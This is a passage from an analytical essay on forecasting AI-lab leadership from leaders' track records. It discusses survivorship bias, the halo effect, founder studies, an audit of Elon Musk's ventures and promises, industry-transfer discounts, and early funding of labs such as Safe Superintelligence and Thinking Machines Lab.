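Senn's 2013 article also describes a case that does need a correction, in which someone measures a single drug 200 times, splits the measurements into ten batches of 20 and reports only the best batch. A biography that leaves out a founder's failures is selective in much the same way. Among the 1,000 equally able founders, about 181 have at least two successes in four ventures. If their biographies leave out the failures, all 181 will seem to have perfect records. On the curve fitted to real founders, leaving out the failures from a record of two successes in four ventures raises the estimated chance of succeeding next time from 31% to 37%.

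In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell showed how missing failures mislead people who study companies. Firms that fail tend to disappear, so a risky practice that has no effect on average performance can look good among the survivors. Suppose 100 cautious firms all earn 5% a year, while 50 bold firms earn 25% and another 50 lose 15% and close. Both groups average 5%, but a later study of the surviving firms would find the bold ones earning five times as much as the cautious ones.

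According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell had the idea at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics, and Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". A founder who gives up early, or can't persuade anyone, loses much less money.

Even a complete record can mislead if we compare it with the wrong group. In another of Senn's examples, a drug's measured strength is 3, while its chemical relatives average 1. If we ignore the relatives, the best estimate of its true strength is 2. If the family has 100 drugs, all with the same true strength, the best estimate falls to about 1. Founders who started companies in the same boom are like a drug family, so a forecaster should compare the computer founders of 1983 with each other rather than with founders in general.

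A long run of good years can also come from one lasting stroke of luck rather than many separate successes. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated industries of 50 firms in which new firms were equally likely to have high or low skill. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When each firm's luck lasted for its whole life, and very large strokes of luck were possible, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards a half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When luck changed every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, because each period was a new test.

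Meta has made a profit every year since it listed its shares in 2012. A forecaster who scored each of those years as a separate success for Mark Zuckerberg would mostly be counting one success, the spread of Facebook, many times.

### Praise that follows the results

People also change how they describe leaders once they know the result. Denrell told Krakovsky that we call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. The management scholar Phil Rosenzweig wrote *The Halo Effect* (2007) about this. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had introduced the term in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. Rosenzweig found the same habit in business journalism. When the network-equipment maker Cisco was growing fast in the late 1990s, journalists praised its attention to customers and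 its skill at buying companies, but they found fault with both after its shares collapsed.

Words such as "relentless" therefore give a forecaster little information beyond the record. If people chose the word because the company did well, using it as further evidence counts the same success twice.

Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001) is the best-known test of what happens next to companies that people admire. Collins and his team began with 1,435 large American companies and found 11 whose shares had done no better than the market for fifteen years, then returned at least three times as much as the market over the next fifteen. They compared these with similar companies that had not improved in this way, so they didn't ignore failure altogether. But they picked the 11 for extreme results, and much of their evidence about management came from interviews and press articles, which Rosenzweig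 thought were distorted by the halo effect.

In September 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, one of the 11 companies featured in Jim Collins's *Good to Great*. Two months later another of the 11, the electronics retailer Circuit City, filed for bankruptcy. The steelmaker Nucor, also on the list, did much better. That year Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt reported that only one of the 11 had continued to beat the market by Collins's measure. Collins has argued that a company's later fall doesn't invalidate what people can learn from its best years. Even if he is right, forecasters need to know what follows those years, and most of these companies went on to more ordinary results.

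### What "Super Founders" can and can't say

For his book *Super Founders* (2021), the venture capitalist Ali Tamaseb gathered data on more than 200 start-ups founded between 2005 and 2018 that reached a value of $1 billion. He compared them with a similar number of randomly chosen start-ups from the same years that had raised at least $3 million but never reached that value. This is a case-control study, which starts from the outcome and looks back for differences.

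Shaywitz (2021), in *Liberating Founders and Investors From Narrative Bias*, reports that 60% of the billion-dollar founders had started a company before, compared with 40% of the others. Of these repeat founders, 70% in the billion-dollar group and 25% in the comparison group had had some success, meaning a sale worth $10 million or revenue of $10 million. Multiplying these percentages gives the full breakdown:

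| Founder's history | Billion-dollar group | Comparison group | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier company succeeded | 42% | 10% | 4.2 |
| Earlier company fell short | 18% | 30% | 0.6 |
| First company | 40% | 60% | 0.7 |

Founders whose earlier company fell short did no better than newcomers, as Gompers and colleagues also found. The publisher's description of *Super Founders* (Hachette UK) gives the 60% figure but not the 40% figure, so readers can't tell from it whether having founded a company before makes any difference.

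As with VCBench, the success rates in Tamaseb's sample don't apply outside it, because he chose how many companies of each kind to include. About 81% of his founders with an earlier success had built a billion-dollar company (42 of every 52), but the figure would have been 30% with ten times as many comparison companies.

To turn the likelihood ratio into a probability, we need a base rate for the kind of company Tamaseb used for comparison. The Kirkus review of *Super Founders* quotes the book's figure that fewer than 0.1% of all start-ups reach $1 billion, but most start-ups never raise $3 million. If 2% of those that do raise it reached $1 billion (an invented figure), a ratio of 4.2 would give a founder with an earlier success about an 8% chance.

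Tamaseb's method probably explains part of why his ratio of 4.2 is higher than the 3.3 from VCBench. He acknowledges that he relied on a lot of subjective judgement, and he had richer information about the winners. In SALT's interview *Ali Tamaseb*, he recalled that the founder of the meditation app Calm had once made $1 million from a web page that sold advertising by the pixel, and that Stripe's founders had sold an earlier company for $4.5 million. Neither amount reaches his $10 million threshold, but the examples show how well people know the early careers of famous founders. Hardly anyone has researched the early career of a founder whose start-up raised $3 million and closed.

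Tamaseb also collected data on 65 factors. Even if none of them mattered, about three would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the gap between 42% and 10%, in two groups of about 200, is much too wide to be one of these false positives.

### Auditing one leader's record

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by checking a leader's record in a fixed order:

1. Write down the date of the forecast and a rule for what counts as success, before looking anything up.
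2. List every venture the person founded, bought or ran, and search specifically for those that closed.
3. Date each venture and its result. Leave out the organisation that the forecast is about and anything after the forecast date.
4. Note what the person actually did there, and who else was in charge.
5. Count the public promises that have come due and how many the person kept on time.

Elon Musk's record is long enough to be a good test. The audit below is as of December 2026 and counts a venture as a success if it has listed its shares, filed to do so, or sold for more than $50 million to a buyer the leader doesn't control. This rule is close to the looser one in the venture capital study. The audit omits xAI because it is the subject of the forecast.

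| Venture | Joined | Musk's role | Result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip2 | 1995 | Co-founder; investors soon hired another chief executive | Sold for about $300 million in 1999 | Yes |
| X.com, later PayPal | 1999 | Co-founder; the board removed him as chief executive in 2000 | Listed and then sold for $1.5 billion in 2002 | Yes |
| SpaceX | 2002 | Founder and chief executive | Filed to list in 2026 | Yes |
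| Tesla | 2004 | Investor and chairman; chief executive since 2008 | Listed in 2010 | Yes |
| SolarCity | 2006 | Chairman; his cousins founded and ran it | Listed in 2012; Tesla bought it in 2016 | Yes |
| Neuralink | 2016 | Co-founder | Private | Undecided |
| The Boring Company | 2016 | Founder | Private | Undecided |
| Thud, a satirical website | 2018 | Funder | Closed in 2019 | No |
| Twitter, now X | 2022 | Owner | xAI took it over in 2025 | No |

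The rule about buyers matters for Twitter, which Musk bought for $44 billion and then merged into another of his companies. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, so a careless list could count SpaceX's share sale three times, once each for SpaceX, X and xAI. SolarCity passes because it went public four years before Tesla bought it, though by then it was short of cash and Musk was Tesla's chairman. The rule also doesn't cover work outside business, such as the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Musk led it in early 2025 after talking of $2 trillion in savings, and by its own count it saved about a tenth of that.

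Feeding different versions of this record into the Beta curve gives the chance that his next venture would succeed by the same sort of rule:

| Way of counting | Record | Chance next time | Odds compared with a first-time founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four famous companies | 4 of 4 | 48% | 3.4 times |
| Every decided venture | 5 of 7 | 45% | 3.1 times |
| The same, with the private companies as failures | 5 of 9 | 40% | 2.5 times |
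| Only ventures he was running when the result came | 2 of 3 | 34% | 1.9 times |

The audit lowers the advantage from 3.4 times to between 2 and 3 times, so his record still looks good. The failures reduce it only a little because the curve gives little weight to any single venture. The narrowest count is probably too harsh, since he helped start Zip2 and X.com even if other people completed the work. That count also gives buying Twitter the same weight as all of SpaceX, which nobody comparing the two directly would do.

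A leader's promises need a separate count, because forecasters often use the leader's own target dates. The New York Times examined more than 600 public commitments that Musk had made about his companies over 15 years, according to Νιάκα (2026), in *Ο Ίλον Μασκ «έταξε» 602 πράγματα. Πόσα από αυτά πέτυχε;*. He met 19% of them on time, and 35% came late or never. Another 33% were too vague to judge or had no clear public outcome, and 13% were not yet due. Of those with a clear outcome, he therefore met about 35% on time. In 2015, he met almost three-quarters of his targets on schedule. The Irish Times' *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk’s moonshots* (2026) also reports that his record of delivering has worsened.

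MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a satirical website, gives Musk a lower score. Of the 73 predictions it lists as settled, 8 came true on time, 14 came true late, 5 came true in part and 46 failed. People who collect predictions for entertainment probably remember the spectacular misses best, so selection may work against Musk here.

We can't say whether 35% is poor without a similar count for other chief executives, and none seems to exist. Large projects of all kinds are usually late. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar with data on more than 16,000 of them, found that only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time, although that is a stricter test.

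It would help to know how many of the 35% that came "late or never" were just late. SpaceX planned to fly its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2013 and did so in 2018, so a forecast that it would eventually fly would have been right even though the planned date was wrong. Musk's forecasts about AI have slipped too. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, a slightly different claim whose date has not yet come. If Musk names a date for a Grok model to take first place, his past promises suggest giving that date no more than about a one-in-three chance. Whether Grok ever takes first place needs a separate forecast.

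## Whether a record carries into a different industry

Elon Musk built cars and rockets before he started an AI company. But most repeat founders in Gompers and colleagues' data stayed in the same industry, so the results mostly describe people who did something similar again.

How much of a leader's advantage carries into a new industry depends on what produced the earlier success. General ability, such as judging people well or staying calm when money runs short, should help anywhere, but knowledge of particular customers, suppliers and machines mostly doesn't transfer.

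### Founders who change industry

Founders do much better in an industry where they have already worked. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) used US government records on 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 to study what set apart the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 start-ups. In a Harvard Business Review article on the same research, they wrote that founders with at least three years' work in the same narrow industry were 85% more likely to build a highly successful company than founders with no relevant experience.

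This measures time spent in an industry, whether or not it went well. By that standard, Dario Amodei's years in AI laboratories count in full, while Musk's years at Tesla and SpaceX count for little. If the 85% advantage held among the twenty AI start-ups counted earlier, 15% of which have led, the twelve whose leader had a research record would each have about an 18% chance of leading, and the other eight about 10%. The actual shares were 8% and 25%, though a change in one or two companies would reverse the order. Azoulay and colleagues studied founders, not just chief executives, and xAI had eleven co-founders besides Musk, including researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, so it didn't lack experience of the field.

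Jing Chen (2013), in *Selection and Serial Entrepreneurs*, tried to separate the effects of ability and learning using the NLSY79, a survey that has followed the same group of Americans since 1979, when they were teenagers or young adults. One method compares people with themselves at different times, which removes the effect of any ability that stays constant. The other, instrumental variables, uses changes in experience that are unrelated to ability. Chen found that ability was the more important reason why people started another business and why the new business did well early on. There was evidence of learning only when the new business was in a sector closely related to the old one.

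This result is encouraging for founders who change industry, since they keep their ability, but it is less certain than it sounds. An earlier version of the paper, Chen (2011), attributed a new business's performance to both ability and learning. In the Texas shop records, Lafontaine and Shaw found that experience in another kind of shop helped less than experience in the same kind, and didn't help people who opened restaurants.

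The most useful numbers come from *Are You Experienced or Are You Talented?* (Eesley and Roberts, 2012), which surveyed graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about every company they had founded. The sample included 2,067 founders, 960 of whom had founded more than one company, and the main analysis used 1,901 observations. Each company a person had founded before was associated with an increase of 0.42 in the logarithm of revenue, or about 53% more revenue.

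The table shows that the gain was smaller in unfamiliar settings. Its middle columns give the increase in log revenue for each earlier company, calculated from Eesley and Roberts's coefficients.

| What changed | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (same or different) | 1.02 | 0.46 | 45% |
| Technology (established or novel) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 43% |
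| Software market (up to 1997, or after the internet boom began) | 0.94 | 0.58 | 61% |

Founders with an earlier company therefore had about 73% more revenue with established technology and 26% more with novel technology. The industry row assumes a founder of average talent. The technology and software differences are only weakly significant, and the 26% is not clearly different from zero.

The software row is the closest to AI, because new technology upset an existing industry. Experience seems to have still helped founders after the boom began, but less than before. Eesley and Roberts conclude that it became harmful, but this seems to rest on a misplaced decimal point. Their text gives the change as −3.63, whereas their results table gives −0.363. The larger figure would mean that each earlier company cut a founder's revenue by more than 90%, which is hard to believe.

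Talent, by contrast, mattered about 20% more in software after the boom began. That could support the view that Musk's talent will carry over to AI, but the measure of talent is partly circular. Eesley and Roberts estimated talent from how much revenue a person's companies consistently earned, including the company whose revenue they were trying to explain. They report that the findings largely hold when they use academic degrees instead, which avoids the circularity but is a crude measure of business talent. Their measure of experience also counts every company a person founded, whether or not it succeeded.

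### Executives who change company

General Electric was long famous for training managers. Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria (2006) followed 20 of its executives who left to run other companies between 1989 and 2001. Investors expected the executives' talent to carry over to their new companies. According to Workforce, a magazine about managing staff, the hiring company's share price jumped in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain across the group was $1.1 billion.

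The executives' later results varied much more. The researchers classed them as cost cutters, growers or managers of cyclical businesses, and checked whether each new company needed that kind of manager. Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a blog about law firms, reports that the nine who matched their new company averaged abnormal returns (returns relative to the expected trend) of +14.1% a year, while the eleven who didn't match averaged −39.8%.

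That gap is too large to accept without checking. *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012), a recruiter's blog post, gives results for the same 20 people ranging from more than +60% a year to −30%. Eleven people can't average −39.8% if nobody did worse than −30%, so one summary must be wrong or use a different measure. By 2006 it was also possible to know how each executive had done, which could have influenced the matching.

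Steve Bennett moved from GE Capital, a lender, to Intuit, which makes accounting software. Both businesses were growing, and Intuit's revenue rose by 17% a year over his first five years. John Trani had run GE's growing plastics business before he took over the toolmaker Stanley Works, where sales were flat and costs mattered most. Three years later, Stanley's abnormal return was −10% a year. Bennett seems to have moved further than Trani in terms of products, but his work changed less.

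*When Do Outside CEOs Underperform?* (Keil, Lavie and Pavićević, 2022) examined 1,275 chief executive appointments at 882 listed American companies from 2001 to 2014. Neither the length nor the breadth of an executive's experience explained how the company did afterwards. Companies did worse when the executive's background didn't fit their industry, size or age, especially when the executive was hired from outside. *The loneliness of the CEOs hired from outside* (Lavie, 2021) gives the example of William Perez, who came to Nike from a maker of household cleaning products. Nike's chairman later said there was "too much of a difference in industries", as well as in companies, brands and culture.

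Keil and colleagues found that hostility towards the new chief executive did more damage than poor fit. Todesco's *Stakeholders' Sentiment Can Make or Break a New CEO* reports that they measured this hostility partly from 27,092 press items. Hostile coverage could cause trouble, but journalists and analysts may also have been hostile because they foresaw it.

Hamori and Koyuncu (2015), however, found in *Experience Matters?* that the lower returns under experienced chief executives were clearest among people who had run a company in the same industry or of a similar size. They suggest that such people repeat what worked last time without noticing what has changed. They tested whether experienced chief executives had inherited weaker companies and found no sign of it. The overall shortfall in returns was about a fifth of a standard deviation and marginally significant. Only 19 of the 501 chief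 executives had previously led a company in a different industry, so the study can't show that changing industry is safe.

Both sets of results may matter less than how widely outcomes vary. Quigley (2019) found that outsiders produce more extreme results than insiders, both good and bad. Leading the frontier is an extreme result, so a group that does worse on average could still produce more leaders. Suppose both groups' results follow bell curves, but outsiders average 0.2 standard deviations less than insiders and have a standard deviation 1.3 times as large. About 4.5% of outsiders would finish more than two of the insiders' standard deviations above the insiders' average, and about 8% would finish equally far below it, compared with 2.3% of insiders in each direction. This may be why an outsider such as Musk can seem a poor choice to a cautious board and a good one to a venture capitalist.

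General skills do have value. *Are Generalists Beneficial to Corporate Shareholders?* (Betzer, Ibel and colleagues, 2017) covers 171 sudden deaths of executives. Share prices fell further when the executive had broader skills, by at least 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of breadth. The effect was larger in companies with fewer growth prospects, where someone has to restructure the business, so it may be smaller at AI laboratories, since few companies have had better growth prospects.

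### What reaching the frontier involves

"Technology" is too broad a category for judging how far a leader has moved from their earlier industry. Reaching the AI frontier involves at least five kinds of work, and a different track record is relevant to each.

For raising money, the relevant record is having persuaded investors to fund something expensive that would not make a profit for years. Musk did this at SpaceX and Tesla. Zuckerberg has done less of it recently, because Meta's advertising profits pay for its AI. A scientific reputation can also attract investors, as Ilya Sutskever's did at Safe Superintelligence. Having sold a company for a high price is weaker evidence that a leader can raise many times that amount.

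A data centre needs land, a grid connection, cooling and thousands of chips that work together, and a delay in any of these holds up the rest. Building factories involves similar problems, so Musk's record is most relevant here. In 2024 xAI said it had built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, and it used gas turbines while waiting for more power from the grid. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has built its own data centres for more than a decade. Leaders who come from research usually have no such record, but they can rent computing power. OpenAI grew using Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic using Amazon's and Google's. Skill at building can help a laboratory move faster or spend less, but a laboratory can lead without it.

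**Recruiting.** A count of famous hires doesn't show how well they will do in a new place. An article published by IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a study in which star Wall Street analysts generally did worse after changing firms, because much of their success had come from their employer and colleagues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* points out that the size of the loss also depends on the job, since some jobs need more knowledge of a particular company. Training a large model takes many people who know the same software and each other's habits, so I expect researchers to be more like the analysts than like people who work alone. Anthropic's founders kept some of those working relationships by leaving OpenAI together.

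The best evidence for a leader is a record of strong researchers joining, staying and producing good work under that person. Amodei and Hassabis had such a record in AI, and Musk had one with engineers at SpaceX. Musk's record is relevant, but AI researchers and rocket engineers want different things from an employer. For example, many researchers want to publish.

A laboratory has to decide which experiments get its limited computing power, often before anyone knows what will work. The relevant record is the research bets a person made early, including those that failed. Amodei's work on GPT-3 is good evidence because in 2020 many researchers doubted that making models larger would achieve so much. Running a factory or a social network does not directly test the ability to choose research directions.

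Even a researcher's record can go out of date. OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 how much models could gain from training to reason at length before answering, and laboratories that had concentrated on making models larger had to adjust. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, had as strong a research record as anyone, but his company, Character.AI, never led the field. If a chief executive leaves research choices to a chief scientist, the chief scientist's record is the relevant one.

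**Turning models into products.** Zuckerberg's record is the most relevant here, because Meta has got billions of people to use its apps. A popular product brings in money and shows which answers people like, though it doesn't make a model better by itself. This should help more on Arena than on an index of correct answers. Musk's success in selling cars is weak evidence about chatbots.

| Part of the work | Builder of factories or rockets | Founder of consumer software | Leading AI researcher |
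|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Data centres and power | Strong | Some | Little |
| Recruiting researchers | Some | Some | Strong |
| Choosing research directions | Little | Little | Strong |
| Turning models into products | Some | Strong | Little |

I rated the relevance of each kind of record by my own judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably move several ratings by a step. The ratings also describe types of leader. Zuckerberg would get "strong" for data centres because of what Meta became.

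We can't forecast who will lead by counting the strong entries, because the parts don't matter equally. The case for the builder is that everyone now knows roughly how to train a good model, so whoever assembles the most computing power soonest will win. The case for the researcher is that rivals with similar computing power still produce models of different quality, and a laboratory can't rent judgement the way it rents chips. A founder of consumer software can argue that AI models are becoming alike and that customers will decide. That is a good argument about profits but a weaker one about which model will rank first.

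Suppose a laboratory must succeed at all five parts to lead, and each has a 68% chance of going well, independently of the others. The chance that all five go well is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. A leader who raises one part to 95% lifts the total to 20%, and one who raises two lifts it to 28%. In reality the parts aren't independent, because money pays for chips and chips attract researchers, but a leader who is excellent at building data centres still has to get the research right.

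### A discount for distance

A simple rule is to raise the published odds ratio for earlier success to the power 0.6 when a leader enters a new field:

discounted ratio = published ratio^0.6

The 0.6 comes from the MIT founders, who kept about half (43% to 61%) of the benefit of experience on unfamiliar ground. That half is relative to founders who stayed on familiar ground, whereas the published venture capital ratio mixes people who stayed in their industry with people who left. If 61% stayed, as in Gompers and colleagues' data, and the rest kept half of the advantage, the published ratio reflects 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5, or about 80%, of the stayers' advantage. Those who left therefore kept 0.5 / 0.8, or roughly 60%, of the published advantage. The calculation uses logarithms, so the 60% becomes a power. If people who leave keep 40% or 60% instead of half, the power is about 0.5 or 0.7.

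| Published odds ratio | Power 0.5 | Power 0.6 | Power 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (one earlier success) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 (low end of Musk's audited record) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 (high end) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

On the middle column, Musk's record multiplies the odds by 1.5 to 1.9 instead of 2 to 3.

Musk's admirers can fairly reply that he had already moved from online maps to payments, rockets and cars, so his record is evidence that his ability carries into new industries. The same number of successes in a single industry would be much weaker evidence of that. This is a reason to use 0.7 for him, or perhaps a little more. I would still keep some discount, because his successes shared money, staff and reputation, and because his purchase of Twitter was also a move into a new field.

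The rule doesn't apply to Amodei, who had no earlier company to discount. The relevant figure for him is the 85% advantage of founders who know their industry. It should raise his odds only slightly against other AI start-ups, because most of their leaders also knew the field.

Studies have measured the direction of the discount in several settings and its rough size in one. The rest is my judgement. I assume that the value of past success fades with distance between industries as fast as the value of experience does, that a pattern in ordinary companies' revenue also holds for an outcome as rare as leading the frontier, and that moving from rockets to AI is a typical change of industry. The choice between 0.5 and 0.7 depends on how one fills in the table of five parts, and no study has tested that.

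## What a record buys, and how to avoid counting it twice

After the discount for changing industry, Elon Musk's record multiplies the odds by 1.5 to 1.9. Some of that advantage comes from his own ability, and some from how other people treat someone who has succeeded before. Investors return his calls, engineers apply for jobs, and suppliers trust him to pay for very large orders. This treatment would help his company even if his earlier successes had been pure luck.

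A forecaster can often look up the money, staff and computing power that a leader has gathered. Raising the leader's estimated chances because of their record, and then again because of these resources, is double counting.

### Success that starts with a gift

It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether success itself brings more success, because able people also succeed repeatedly. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) describes how Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues got around this problem by handing out small successes at random on four websites.

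| Random gift | What the researchers counted | With the gift | Without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donation to a new Kickstarter project | Further donations | 70% | 39% | 3.6 |
| An endorsement of a product review on Epinions | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 90% | 77% | 2.7 |
| Twelve signatures on a Change.org petition | At least one more signature | 66% | 52% | 1.8 |
| An award to a very active Wikipedia editor | Another award within five months | 40% | 31% | 1.5 |

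Chance decided who got the gifts, so ability can't explain these gaps. The odds ratios are about as large as those for founders with an earlier success, which ranged from 1.6 in the older venture capital data to about 3.3 in the newer data. A head start alone could therefore produce an advantage as large as the one a good record seems to give.

It may not do so for founders, because giving a few dollars to a stranger's project is a much smaller decision than investing a billion. In the study, larger gifts also didn't bring proportionally more success, and help made the most difference to people who had started with very little.

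One of the four results could also have been due to chance: the petitions given extra signatures went on to collect 2.32 more on average, against 1.74 for the others. To test whether the effect was real, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more signers, but only about one extra for every 150 initial signatures. The test left out ways in which early success might matter more, such as a place on the site's front page or a message from a friend.

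The experiments all measured approval from other people. Investors and job applicants also give approval, so a leader's reputation can attract money and staff, which in turn strengthen the reputation. Reputation can't directly win votes on Arena, where the models are anonymous. It can help a laboratory reach first place there only by helping it build a better model, usually by attracting money, people and chips.

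### Investors who got lucky early

Venture capital is a closer comparison, with large sums at stake. Firms that do well with one fund tend to do well with the next, and people usually attribute this to skill. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson tested that explanation on American venture investments from 1961 to 2008 in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (working paper 2018, journal article 2020).

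About 20% of the investments ended with the company listing its shares. If an investment firm had one more listing among its first ten investments, the rate for its later investments was about 1.6 percentage points (8%) higher. Roughly half of this advantage came from where and when the firms invested. Among investments made in the same year, state, industry and funding stage, the relative advantage was about 4%.

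Nanda and colleagues then used the results of *other* firms that had invested in the same places at the same times to isolate the part of early success that didn't depend on a firm's own choice of companies. A firm's talent for picking companies can't affect how its rivals' companies do, so this measure reflects only the luck of investing in a booming market. It predicted later success as strongly as the firm's own early results did. Successful firms were also no better than others at choosing promising industries when they expanded into ones that were new to them.

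Early success did change the investments firms could get. Successful firms joined larger groups of investors and put more of their money into later rounds, when it is easier to see which start-ups are doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining advantage. Nanda and colleagues conclude that founders and other investors took early success as a sign of quality and offered the lucky firms better deals. The effect faded but lasted a decade or more.

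The contrast with mutual funds supports this reading. Anyone can buy a listed share, so a fund manager's reputation doesn't give access to better ones, and there is almost no link between a fund's past and later performance. In venture capital, founders choose their investors. An AI laboratory with enough money can rent ordinary computing power, much as a fund buys shares. The best researchers and the first deliveries of a new chip are more like sought-after start-ups, because somebody decides who gets them, so a leader's record should matter more in competing for them.

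Founders may differ from investors, who pick companies that other people run. A founder makes decisions every day, and Gompers and colleagues found that the managerial part of a founder's first success carried over to the second company. The evidence from venture firms that success can persist with almost no difference in ability may therefore not apply to people who run AI laboratories.

### Whose record investors reward

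Founders' records help them raise money. David Hsu (2007) surveyed 149 young technology companies and found that founders who had started companies before, especially profitable ones, were more likely to get venture capital through an investor they already knew. Investors also valued their companies more highly. Companies whose founders recruited executives through their own contacts had higher valuations too. In the then-new internet industry, founding teams that included someone with a doctorate also had an advantage. Hsu saw the doctorate as a signal to investors, who had little other evidence to judge by. That could help explain why AI investors give so much money to researchers who have never run a company.

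Hsu's result on valuations conflicts with that of Gompers and colleagues, who found no such premium. His sample is much smaller, and founders can also benefit from a good record in other ways. In 2003 Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capitalists gave serial entrepreneurs more control over their boards and more of the money up front.

How much a founder's record helps them raise money also depends on their gender. Hebert and colleagues compared men and women who had founded the same start-up together, so both had the same record. Among those who later founded another venture-backed company, women raised 24.6% less than their male co-founders if the first company had succeeded and 53.3% less if it had failed. Men benefited from having founded a company before, whether or not it had succeeded, while women got smaller deals after a failure and no larger ones after a success.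 The researchers found no sign that the men were better founders.

Two people with the same record can raise very different amounts of money. A forecaster will do better to look up the actual sum than to guess it from the record.

### Billions before a model

Some AI laboratories have raised large sums before they had anything to sell, which makes it easier to see what investors were paying for.

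Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a founder's record attracting money. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, and had been OpenAI's chief scientist. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) gives the company's funding history. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after it started, at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in 2025. By then investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product or revenue, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The market-data company PitchBook puts the total raised at $7 billion, so more than half of the money may have come in without an announcement. In July 2026 only 33 people listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn.

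That month the chipmaker Nvidia took a large stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), reportedly for $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It also got access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing platform (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*). Sutskever's record brought his company money, chips and a supplier's help at the same time.

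Reputation may not be the whole explanation. Nvidia said it made the deal after a close look at Safe Superintelligence's secret research, so its investment may reflect information that outsiders lack. Nvidia also sells the chips that AI companies need, which gives it a reason to invest that doesn't depend on Safe Superintelligence winning.

In early August an investor said SSI's first model would come out that month, 机器之心 reported. On 26 August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still described the launch as possibly imminent. On 22 November SSI had no model in Arena's top ten.

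**Thinking Machines Lab** has made more of its work public. Mira Murati had led the development of ChatGPT and other products at OpenAI. Her company raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, before it had a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt). 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* attributes much of the attention the company gets to Murati's standing in the industry.

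The model, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), came out in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the company trained it from scratch and let anyone download it. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company admitted it was not the best model available. It trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and some Chinese ones. According to 董, its design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and it was trained partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Murati had raised $2 billion on her fame, but some of the technical ideas came from Chinese laboratories whose leaders were far less well known to American investors.

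The valuation kept rising anyway. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at $40 billion or more, over three times the 2025 figure. Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reported that in November the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at that valuation, although a third of its team had left, some for Meta. Investors may have seen promising work that isn't public, or they may have been paying for Murati's reputation. We can't tell which from the increase alone, because valuations were also rising across the industry.

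Three older laboratories also raised money before releasing anything, and their results are easier to judge.

| Laboratory | Leader | Raised before its first model or product | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | About $700 million, 2021–22 | Has led Arena |
| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman | About $225 million, 2022 | Gave up frontier models in 2024 |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | €105 million, 2023 | Reached Arena's top ten in 2024, outside it in November 2026 |
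| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | About $7 billion, plus Nvidia's stake | No model by late August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | $2 billion, 2025 | Released models in 2026, outside the top ten in November |

Five hand-picked companies can't give a success rate, and amounts from different years aren't comparable, because a sum that paid for a leading model in 2022 would pay for only a small part of one now. The table does show that raising a large sum doesn't guarantee success. A leader's record also isn't the only reason investors provide early money. About $500 million of Anthropic's early funding came in 2022 from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who shared the founders' concern about the dangers of AI.

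Forecasters should also count money received rather than money pledged, since famous leaders attract pledges too. When OpenAI launched in 2015, its backers, including Musk, had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations.

### A worked example of double counting

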